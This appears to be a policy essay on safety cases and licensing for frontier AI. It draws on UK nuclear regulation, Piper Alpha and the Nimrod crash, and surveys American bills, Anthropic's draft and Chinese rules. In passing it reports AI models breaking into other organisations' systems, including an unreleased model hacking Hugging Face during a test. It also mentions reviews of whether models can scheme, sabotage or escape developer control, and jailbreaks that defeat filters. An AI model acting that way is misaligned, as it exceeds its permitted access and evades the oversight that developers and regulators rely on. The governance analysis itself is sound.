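A company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it can build or run a nuclear installation in Britain. The licence covers one site and comes with 36 standard conditions, listed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). These matter most for safety cases:

| Condition | What the operator must do | What ONR can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Produce safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning | Demand copies |
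| 23 | Work out safe operating limits in the safety case and stay within them | Approve the limits, which the operator then cannot change alone |
| 19 and 21 | Divide construction and commissioning into stages where appropriate | Forbid the next stage without its consent |
| 20 and 22 | Grade each change by its importance to safety, and justify it | Require consent for a change; halt work on an existing plant |
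| 15 | Review safety cases periodically | Order a review |
| 30 and 31 | Shut down for inspection when necessary | Order a shutdown and forbid a restart without its consent |

Condition 23 turns the safety case into rules for daily work. If the case assumes that a temperature will stay below a certain level, staff have to keep it there. Under a similar licence, the invented developer of version 2 might be legally required to retrain its filters as often as its safety case assumed.

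The operator must also have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations. The operator can reject the committee's advice, but it has to tell ONR and explain why.

Hold points are points at which work stops until somebody agrees to continue. The operator sets them, and ONR chooses which ones also need its own consent. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) explains one such decision at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset. The operator wanted to install the first reactor's pressure vessel, a steel container weighing almost 500 tonnes that will hold the nuclear fuel. Nobody could show that the consequences would be tolerable if the vessel broke, so the safety case has to use several lines of evidence to show that it will not break.

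Moving the vessel into the building posed little direct nuclear danger. ONR required consent anyway, partly because of earlier quality problems at the French factory and irregular records at a Japanese company that made nuclear forgings. It also wanted to publish its reasons for trusting such an important component.

The operator's own review panel, internal regulator and safety committee considered the case first. ONR's inspectors then checked 20 points that the operator had not settled when the vessel left the factory. They allowed six to stay open because the remaining work was only confirmatory and would be finished before the plant's hot tests. An operator can therefore pass a hold point with some questions still open, but somebody outside the company has to agree on which ones can wait.

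Permission also remains subject to review. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors, describes short reviews every year or at planned shutdowns, a full review about every ten years, and an extra review after an incident. In the full review, the operator compares an old plant with current standards for new plants and makes any improvements that are reasonably practicable.

Between reviews, the operator has to control changes, including those to procedures and the safety case itself. A separate condition covers reorganisations and staff cuts that could affect safety. In June 2026, inspectors visited Hinkley Point C's offices to check how the company tracks design changes during installation and commissioning. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) records a green rating for the inspection.

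### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump, apparently unaware that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Light liquid fuel probably leaked from the temporary cover, and it exploded. The fire pumps were set to manual to protect divers, and nobody managed to start them. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire. Gas pipelines then burst, and the disaster killed 167 people.

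Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and reported in 1990. At the time of the disaster, offshore operators had to follow detailed regulations, many about particular equipment. A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks earlier without finding its main weaknesses. It had a poor handover between shifts, walls built to resist fire but not explosions, and pipelines connecting it to other platforms, which were dangerous in combination. An inspector who checked one rule at a time could easily miss how these weaknesses would interact.

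Cullen recommended that every operator examine its whole installation and set out the results in a safety case. He also wanted the government to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992, and the current version dates from 2015. An operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and controlled the risks, and that its management and auditing are adequate. It cannot run the platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. After that, it must follow the procedures in the case or face prosecution. It must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years and get acceptance again before making a material change.

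Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied that the operator's approach would control the risks if carried out as described. The regulator does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains legally responsible. By contrast, the certificates in Ball's plan for AI would protect developers from many lawsuits.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Operators in both industries have to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Under a test that English judges set out in a 1949 coal-mining case, an operator can leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* summarises this as two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should it not do it?

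A safety case can meet a numerical limit and still fail. British law limits the dose a member of the public may receive from work with radiation to 1 millisievert a year. Suppose a power station would expose its nearest neighbours to 0.5 millisieverts a year, and a cheap filter would cut that to 0.25. The higher dose is within the limit, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can reject the case unless the operator has a good reason for leaving out the filter.

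The test is stricter than the Hand formula, which American courts use for negligence. Under the Hand formula, the developer of version 2 could refuse to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard to prevent $1 million of expected harm. British law sets no figure for gross disproportion, but ONR's guide records a suggestion of about ten times the benefit for higher risks to the public. At that ratio, the developer would have to buy the safeguard unless it cost more than about $10 million a year.

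If the developer had already reduced the risk to its own limit of 1 in 10,000,000, the expected harm would be only $1,000 a year. The suggested factor for low risks is about two, so the developer could refuse any safety measure that cost more than about $2,000. The rule matters most where the numerical limit is loose or missing, and most AI companies' policies have no such limit.

An operator cannot argue that it can't afford a safety measure, although it can count lost profit as a cost. It also can't count risks and costs outside its own business. Applied to AI, the second rule would stop a developer from excusing a missing safeguard by pointing to a rival's more dangerous model. ONR itself may consider risks elsewhere when it decides what action to take, so the regulator would judge any argument about marginal risk.

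Inspectors usually ask whether the operator has followed relevant good practice, meaning measures that are normally enough in similar circumstances. In most cases they do not need a calculation. For new kinds of risk, including those from frontier AI, good practice is only a starting point.

The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an independent taskforce, argues that the rule can also be too demanding, sometimes forcing risk ever lower for negligible benefit. ONR generally stops pressing for improvements once the yearly dose to people outside a site falls to 0.02 millisieverts. This is the dose that would give a person a one in a million yearly risk of death, assuming a 5 per cent risk per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, about 135 times that level, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.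 In a statement to Parliament, the government promised an expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret tolerable risk.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

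He found these faults:

- The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.
- BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but presented the job to the ministry as finished.
- Its analysts considered the part of the aircraft where the fire later started and wrongly judged such a fire to be very unlikely.
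- The ministry's project team gave the work to someone too junior and did not read the reports carefully.
- QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

The danger had also grown as the Nimrod was modified. The aircraft had a hot air duct from the start, and engineers added a cooling system fed by more hot ducts around 1979. In 1982, during the Falklands War, the air force fitted equipment for refuelling in flight, but nobody properly assessed the combination. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model, its memory and its tools separately.

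The ministry operated the aircraft, wrote the safety rules and accepted the safety case, so no outside regulator could reject the case. Most AI companies are in a similar position when they judge their own safety cases. Haddon-Cave called for a more independent military regulator, and the ministry set one up in 2010.

An independent regulator does not prevent excessive paperwork, however. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases in general were too long, that consultants wrote them and that the people running the equipment had too little say. The UK government's review of nuclear regulation found similar problems 16 years later, in an industry with a powerful regulator. Because operators needed approval, they wrote for the inspector rather than for the staff who run the plant. They overcomplicated their safety cases to avoid being challenged, and consultants profited from the complexity.

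In June, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance intended to make safety cases practical documents again. A wider overhaul is under way. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) describes planned legislation to carry out the review's 47 recommendations. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that regulators told ministers in September how they would speed up licensing.

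### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Few empirical studies show whether safety cases work, according to a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli and others that Buhl and colleagues cite. Buhl and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which practitioners mostly considered safety cases effective. Practitioners' opinions are some evidence, since they see faults that get fixed before anyone is hurt, but many of them make a living from safety cases, which may bias them.

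Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. However, operators and the government made many other changes after 1988, including to emergency valves on pipelines, permits for maintenance work and the regulator itself, so the effect of the safety cases is very hard to isolate.

Because disasters are rare, accident records also provide only weak evidence of whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry without safety cases has a disaster every 20 years on average, and that safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of no disaster in 30 years is then about 22 per cent without safety cases (e^(−30/20)) and 47 per cent with them (e^(−30/40)), so a 30-year period without a disaster is only about twice as likely if safety cases work.

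Methods other than safety cases can also have good records. After losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, the US Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that relies on strict technical requirements, detailed records and repeated audits. The navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and critic of safety cases, cites SUBSAFE as an example of a better approach. However, SUBSAFE is an imperfect comparison for AI because the navy controls the design and use of its submarines far more closely than a government could control an AI company's products.

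The argument for requiring safety cases rests mainly on reasoning and on what investigators found after particular accidents. Those findings support looking at the whole system, but the Nimrod aircraft crash is strong evidence that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because people who rely on it may stop looking for danger.

### Safety cases or specific rules

A regulator could instead tell AI developers exactly which tests and safeguards to use. Such rules are easier for the public to understand and for officials to enforce consistently, but they can become outdated. Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which safety cases are the better choice. In 2024 they thought most of these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI, and the events of 2026 mostly support that view.

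| Condition | Does it hold in 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good rules are hard to write and to keep current | Mostly | OpenAI and Anthropic were both reworking their own policies during 2026 |
| Developers know more than regulators | Yes | METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey after the company shared the questions |
| The risk is high | For some models | OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks; METR rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low |
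| Few firms are affected | Yes | METR's list of published safety policies in December 2025 covered twelve companies |
| Those firms can bear the cost | Yes, for the largest | The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took roughly 80 working days in total |

The cost of review is small for a company that spends billions on computing, but delay could cost far more, especially if competitors in other countries do not need permission.

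Officials who know too little to write good rules may also know too little to spot a bad argument, so the second condition supports safety cases less than it appears to. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. That is plausible, since finding a flaw in a plan is usually easier than making one, but a regulator still needs staff who can find the flaws. ONR has over 600 staff and recovers about 95 per cent of its costs from the industry. Without comparable expertise, an AI regulator would depend on the developers' own account of what is safe.

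Regulators can also combine safety cases with fixed rules. According to the UK government's review, no large nuclear country relies entirely on either approach, and Britain uses safety cases alongside fixed legal dose limits. An AI regulator could already set firm rules for reporting incidents and keeping records, and require a safety case for questions such as whether version 2's safeguards are good enough.

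### What a reactor has that a model lacks

Reactor designs are stable, so safety evidence from one unit can support approval of the next. ONR approved installation of the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C much faster than the first, after a single readiness inspection. It attributes this to confidence gained on the first vessel, and expects the lessons to carry over to an identical plant at Sizewell (*Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation*, 2026). AI developers, by contrast, rarely build the same model twice. Even a close successor can behave worse, as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra showed, so evidence about one version may be a poor guide to the next.

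Nuclear engineers can also draw on decades of records of accidents, near misses and equipment failures. An AI model's record loses much of its value when a different model replaces it. Even a long record can mislead, as the Nimrod aircraft's 30 years of flying did.

Operating limits are harder to set for a general-purpose AI model than for a reactor. A reactor does one main job in one place, so its operator can specify safe temperatures and pressures. People use the same AI model to write software, study viruses and run businesses, often with tools its developer has never seen. A licence could limit who gets access and require certain filters, but nobody could list every safe use in advance. A shutdown order would work on the developer's own servers but would not stop someone from running a stolen copy.

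Licensing of this kind may also be too slow for the pace of AI releases. ONR announced in July 2023 that the first vessel would need its consent, and the operator installed it in November 2024. At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 22-fold in those 16 months. Much of that time went on preparation rather than review, but a frontier model could stop being new during a wait of even a few months.

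Nuclear regulation offers a partial answer, because ONR can approve an operator's procedures for grading changes and reserve its consent for the important ones. Similarly, an AI regulator could let the developer of version 2 update its filters every day under agreed procedures, but require a new safety case before the developer connected the model to laboratory equipment.

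## Licences for frontier AI models

Some proposals would require a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model by showing that it is safe enough, much as a nuclear operator has to persuade its regulator before going ahead. Others would give the government a power to block a release, but only if it shows that the model is dangerous. Politicians describe both as ways to stop dangerous AI, but when doubts about a model's safety remain, as they usually do with frontier models, only the licence requirement prevents its release.

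### Version 2 under each rule

As an example with invented standards, suppose government experts have studied the developer's finished safety case for version 2. To get a licence, the developer must make the experts at least 95 per cent sure that the risk is below the limit. The experts must show that the risk is more likely than not above the limit if they want to block the release.

| Experts' estimate of the chance that version 2 exceeds its risk limit | If the developer needs a licence | If the government must justify a block |
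|---|---|---|
| 3% | Release | Release |
| 30% | No release | Release |
| 70% | No release | No release |

In the middle row, the experts think version 2 is probably safe enough, but the red team wrote all its attacks in English and nobody knows how well the filters work in other languages. If the developer needs a licence, it has to pay for more tests. If the government has the burden of proof, the developer can release the model without finding out.

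Many real models would probably fall in that row. Barrett and colleagues' review, for example, left open whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. A strict licensing agency could have refused permission on that basis, but a court would have had little reason to block the model.

Which rule is better depends on which mistake costs more. Call the cost of releasing a model that is too dangerous H, the cost of holding back a safe one B, and the chance that the model is too dangerous p. Releasing it has an expected cost of p × H, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Holding back is cheaper when:

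p > B / (B + H)

If a bad release and an unnecessary delay are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, as in the blocking rule above. If a bad release is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 5 per cent, as in the licensing rule. Making the government prove danger is therefore sensible for a slightly better chatbot, but hard to defend for a model that might help novices kill 1,000 people.

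The burden of proof also affects what a developer wants to find out. If the government has to justify blocking a model, missing evidence helps the developer, because the government cannot cite the results of tests that nobody ran. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring certain tests, but the developer still has no reason to run any others.

A review deadline can shift the burden from the developer to the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more. This resembles a licence, except that the developer could release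 the model without approval if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed agency could therefore let a model through without finishing its review. If the law instead barred release until the agency approved, the same staff shortage could block every model, so either rule needs enough staff to work.

### Four proposals for American law

OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a later shift towards having companies write and publish safety frameworks. The idea of requiring approval before release returned to Congress in late 2026, after several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

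The clearest example of a proposed licence is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, and that independent verification organisations would test models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

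A safety case would need the developer's argument that its test results are good enough, as well as the results themselves. For approval to depend on a safety case, the regulator would have to require that argument, state how much risk it will accept and reopen the decision when the model changes. Without these steps, MONITOR could become a licence based on a checklist.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were used internally or released. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The strictness of the system would depend on the standards. If they required a developer to demonstrate safety, the system would work like a licence, but if they only listed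 tests, the Secretary would have to prove that a model that had passed them all was still dangerous.

Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, seems to favour the stricter reading. In the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. A safety case is a good way to show this, though test scores alone could also count as "homework".

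Oversight under the SAFE AI Act would continue after a model passed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the serious bills but criticise its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks models can complete would increase 32-fold in that period.

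### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The bill's main licences would go to organisations that assess AI developers. To get one, an organisation would have to submit a plan, including its tests and methods, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

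The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Licensed reviewers would assess only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The reviewers would examine each company's framework, governance, monitoring and treatment of detected risks. They could include a safety case in their method, but the bill does not require one.

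The reviewer would have to judge whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a weak standard for version 2. With its poorer safeguards, the model had an expected harm of $1 million a year, so it would pass with $2 million of benefits, even though its risk is 1,000 times the developer's own limit. With no safeguards, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, and a popular product might still pass. British operators, by contrast, must adopt any further safety measure that is reasonably practicable, however large the benefits already are.

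The reviewer would lose its own licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and the developer had ignored it. This would give the reviewer a good reason to record its doubts.

To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text defines this as a "present or impending" risk of the kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model can pose such a risk today even if the disaster is years away, so a determined Secretary might be able to act before there is an emergency. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

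Trahan announced a revised bill on 19 November. It would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in several areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three in Congress because it has no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but developers would not need its prior approval.

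### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill puts the heaviest burden on the government. *Politico* published a leaked copy in October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report on new models. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

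Only Commerce could then try to stop the model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Suppose somebody finds a jailbreak a month after version 2 is released, and it gets the model to answer most harmful requests. Under the rewritten safety claim discussed earlier, this discovery is a condition for withdrawal. The government's best evidence might then be that the argument for release has failed by the developer's own standard. But the government would still have to prove to the judge that a disaster was a near-term risk, because a failed safety case shows only that the developer's reasons for confidence no longer hold.

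Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists several further obstacles. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap audits that cause little trouble. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

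Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security than FRONTIER, and includes ways to handle models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on overriding state law.

There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge, since officials can misuse a power to close down a company's main product, but the judge need not act first. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency, and the holder can then appeal quickly to a separate body. A similar rule for AI would let the government stop version 2 on the day somebody found the jailbreak, as long as it could justify the order soon afterwards.

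| Proposal | Who examines the model or company | Who can stop a release | If doubts remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Depends on the safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, by recommending changes | The model waits unless the NSA misses its deadline |
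| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release goes ahead |

None of these proposals is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January and may get some Republican help, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. The September accord between the White House and the leading companies relies mostly on voluntary measures, including the use of auditors.

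California may move sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state's government that include emergency shutdown orders, continuous oversight by independent evaluators and limits on the computing power companies use for automated AI research. A shutdown order is a power to block, and evaluators already inside a company would make one easier to justify.

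### The unofficial licences of summer 2026

The United States has tried something close to licensing without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that set up voluntary reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licences or compulsory approval before release.

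It also told several agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities and deciding which models the scheme covered. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August.

The administration acted sooner. It suspended public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest frontier model, from 12 June to the end of the month because of security fears. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of American companies, at the government's request.

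Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this was effectively licensing. He complained that nobody, including the officials who decided, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He therefore expected them to refuse every request until they had a standard, and doubted that they could write a good one soon. CAISI's new head had lost the job within days, and its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of the period.

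Ball accepted that the dangers were real and the government had to act. His prediction of constant refusals was too pessimistic, since Anthropic got Fable back within weeks and OpenAI had released newer models by the autumn. But in December Hashim and colleagues still described MONITOR's approval requirement as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach.

If the government had published a safety-case standard in May, it might have asked developers to show that a model would not significantly increase the risk of a major cyberattack, list the evidence for each claim and say what would change the conclusion. Anthropic could then have prepared a case for Fable before release. Officials who wanted to suspend access would have had to identify a claim they no longer believed, and Anthropic would have known which tests or safeguards might restore their confidence in it.

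Such a standard might also have lasted longer than a list of measures. Ball feared that any standard written in June could be irrelevant by September. That risk is serious for a rule that specifies particular filters or test scores, but smaller for one that requires the developer to justify whatever filters it uses.

It would not have solved the whole problem. Somebody would still have had to decide how large an increase in risk was acceptable, and Ball had complained that officials did not know what would satisfy them. The government would also have needed staff who could assess the argument. If the most important tests were classified, Anthropic might have failed one without learning why. The government could have partly solved this by publishing the general requirement and giving the details to a few company employees with security clearances.

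### A federal agency or an industry body

The federal agency that Amodei proposed in June 2026, modelled on aviation regulation, would be a more permanent arrangement. Hassabis's industry-funded standards body would be too, once its voluntary tests became compulsory.

Hassabis's version could start sooner, because companies can set up a voluntary body without an act of Congress, and it could pay technical staff more than the government does. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Member firms fund that body, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Without similar government oversight, an AI body would depend on the companies whose products it might have to reject. It might also lack secret intelligence about weapons and attackers. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act,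 argues that outside testers don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace a government review.

Amodei's agency would have clearer legal authority, but the aviation comparison also shows that a regulator can certify a product whose safety analysis is out of date. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Late in development, Boeing made an automatic flight-control system much more powerful without properly updating the safety analysis it had given the FAA. Bad sensor data triggered the system on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. An AI developer that improved a model during a long review could easily end up with a safety case that described a weaker version.

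Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists further proposals that Amodei published on 30 November. Companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors.

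These ideas are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's October draft, under which the Commerce Department could not set safety standards and had to ask a judge to approve every block. If the company now supports the stronger version, it should rewrite the bill.

Either body could rely on standard tests instead of safety cases. This choice would matter most for a model like version 2, which passes the threshold for dangerous capabilities and which its developer can release only if its safeguards work. A standard test can measure how often the filters fail, but someone still has to argue that this failure rate is low enough.

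### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union does not license general-purpose models. A developer that follows the Code of Practice sends the AI Office its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, normally by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for an answer. The European Commission can later require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer therefore has to make something close to a safety case, but the regulator has to act to stop a release. This is probably the easiest system in force to turn into a licence, because lawmakers would mainly need to add a waiting period and a formal decision.

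Britain licenses nuclear reactors based on safety cases but has been slow to regulate AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no power to block a release. In 2024 the new Labour government promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance telling companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones.

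This licence depends on a fixed test, which gives companies the clarity that Ball wanted. But most of the questions are about topics such as banned political content and discrimination, so a pass is poor evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A 95 per cent refusal rate would also be far too low for version 2, whose safeguards have to stop all but 1 in 100,000 attempts.

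### Objections to licensing models

A licensing authority would have great power over a few very valuable companies. It could favour firms that flatter the government and delay those that criticise it. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit this favouritism but not eliminate it. Ball adds that restricted releases leave the best models with organisations that are already powerful, including the government. The absence of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic in June, and a statute with clear limits might have protected it better than an order that described the whole scheme as voluntary.

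The companies may also gain power over the authority, because they employ most of the experts, can offer its staff better jobs and could help write rules that only they can afford to follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. It also warns that the strength of any approval requirement is limited by CAISI's staff and tools. Parliament lets Britain's nuclear regulator recover most of its costs from the industry, and Congress could do the same for an AI agency, so that companies would pay for the reviewers but not choose them.

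Delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before rivals catch up. Suppose version 2 would earn $100 million a month until a better model replaced it on a fixed date. A 60-day review would then cost the developer $200 million. Suppose also that an undetected flaw would create a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion disaster over a year of use, which is $1 billion of expected harm. The review would be worth its cost if it had more than a 1 in 5 chance of finding and fixing such a flaw. For a small update to a familiar model, the chance of finding one would be far lower, and a full review would be wasteful.

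A developer can shorten the wait for a licence by starting its safety case during training and showing early drafts to the regulator. Ball raises a harder problem: companies improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model. Laboratory tests can't fully replace this. A regulator could approve a release in stages, first to a few thousand verified customers and then more widely, with a revised safety case at each stage. This would give the developer some evidence from real use while limiting how many people an early mistake could affect.

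A licence to release a model can also miss harm that happens before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so it would not have needed one. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would probably not have applied as drafted. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, but it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began during a test.

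The obvious reply is to require approval for internal use as well, as the SAFE AI Act draft comes close to doing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds it practical in principle to check a model before it helps build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. Neither question can be settled by a safety case, which can only show the person deciding what they would have to believe to judge the model safe enough.

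A decision to allow the release of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is effectively final. A regulator can order a company to switch off its own service but cannot recall downloaded copies. Users can also remove most safeguards, so the developer would usually have to rely on an inability argument. That would still allow the release of many useful models, though not version 2.

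Foreign developers could ignore an American licence. Congress could keep their services out of the American market, but someone in the United States could still download the weights from abroad. If foreign open-weight models match version 2's abilities six months later, refusing version 2 a licence delays the spread of those abilities by about six months. The delay may be worthwhile, but only if someone uses it to improve vaccines, screen orders for dangerous DNA or negotiate with other governments. A licensing authority also has to consider marginal risk at some point, because refusing version 2 achieves little once equally dangerous models are freely available.

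### Licensing companies instead of models

Some of these problems come from treating each model as a separate product. In 2025 Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for regulating the companies that spend the most on frontier research. The computing power used in a single training run is becoming a poor guide to danger, and many risks come from how a company protects, tests and uses its models internally. A rule for the company would cover these practices without needing a new decision for every update.

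Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, has proposed a very strong version of this idea. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to authorise any AI business valued at $1 billion or more. The company would have to renew its charter every ten years, and its executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need separate approval. The framework does not define an AI company, and it includes rules on unions, board seats and ownership that have little to do with a particular model's safety. Having Congress vote on individual companies would also make favouritism more likely.

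A more basic weakness of company licences is that a well-run developer can still build a dangerous model. OpenAI's checks caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but nobody could have predicted them from an assessment of the company a few months earlier. The safety case for each new version of a model therefore has to include facts about that version.

Company rules can also have gaps. The FRONTIER Act's July text would treat a business as a large developer only if it had both $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would escape the duties on large developers, even if its unreleased model were the most capable in the world. A test based on spending alone would close that gap.

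Lorica prefers applying existing laws to the uses of AI in each sector. This works well for uses such as medical chatbots, where a health regulator already understands the possible harm, but badly when a model could help terrorists build biological weapons. Terrorists don't work in a regulated sector, and the best chance to prevent the harm comes before they get the model.

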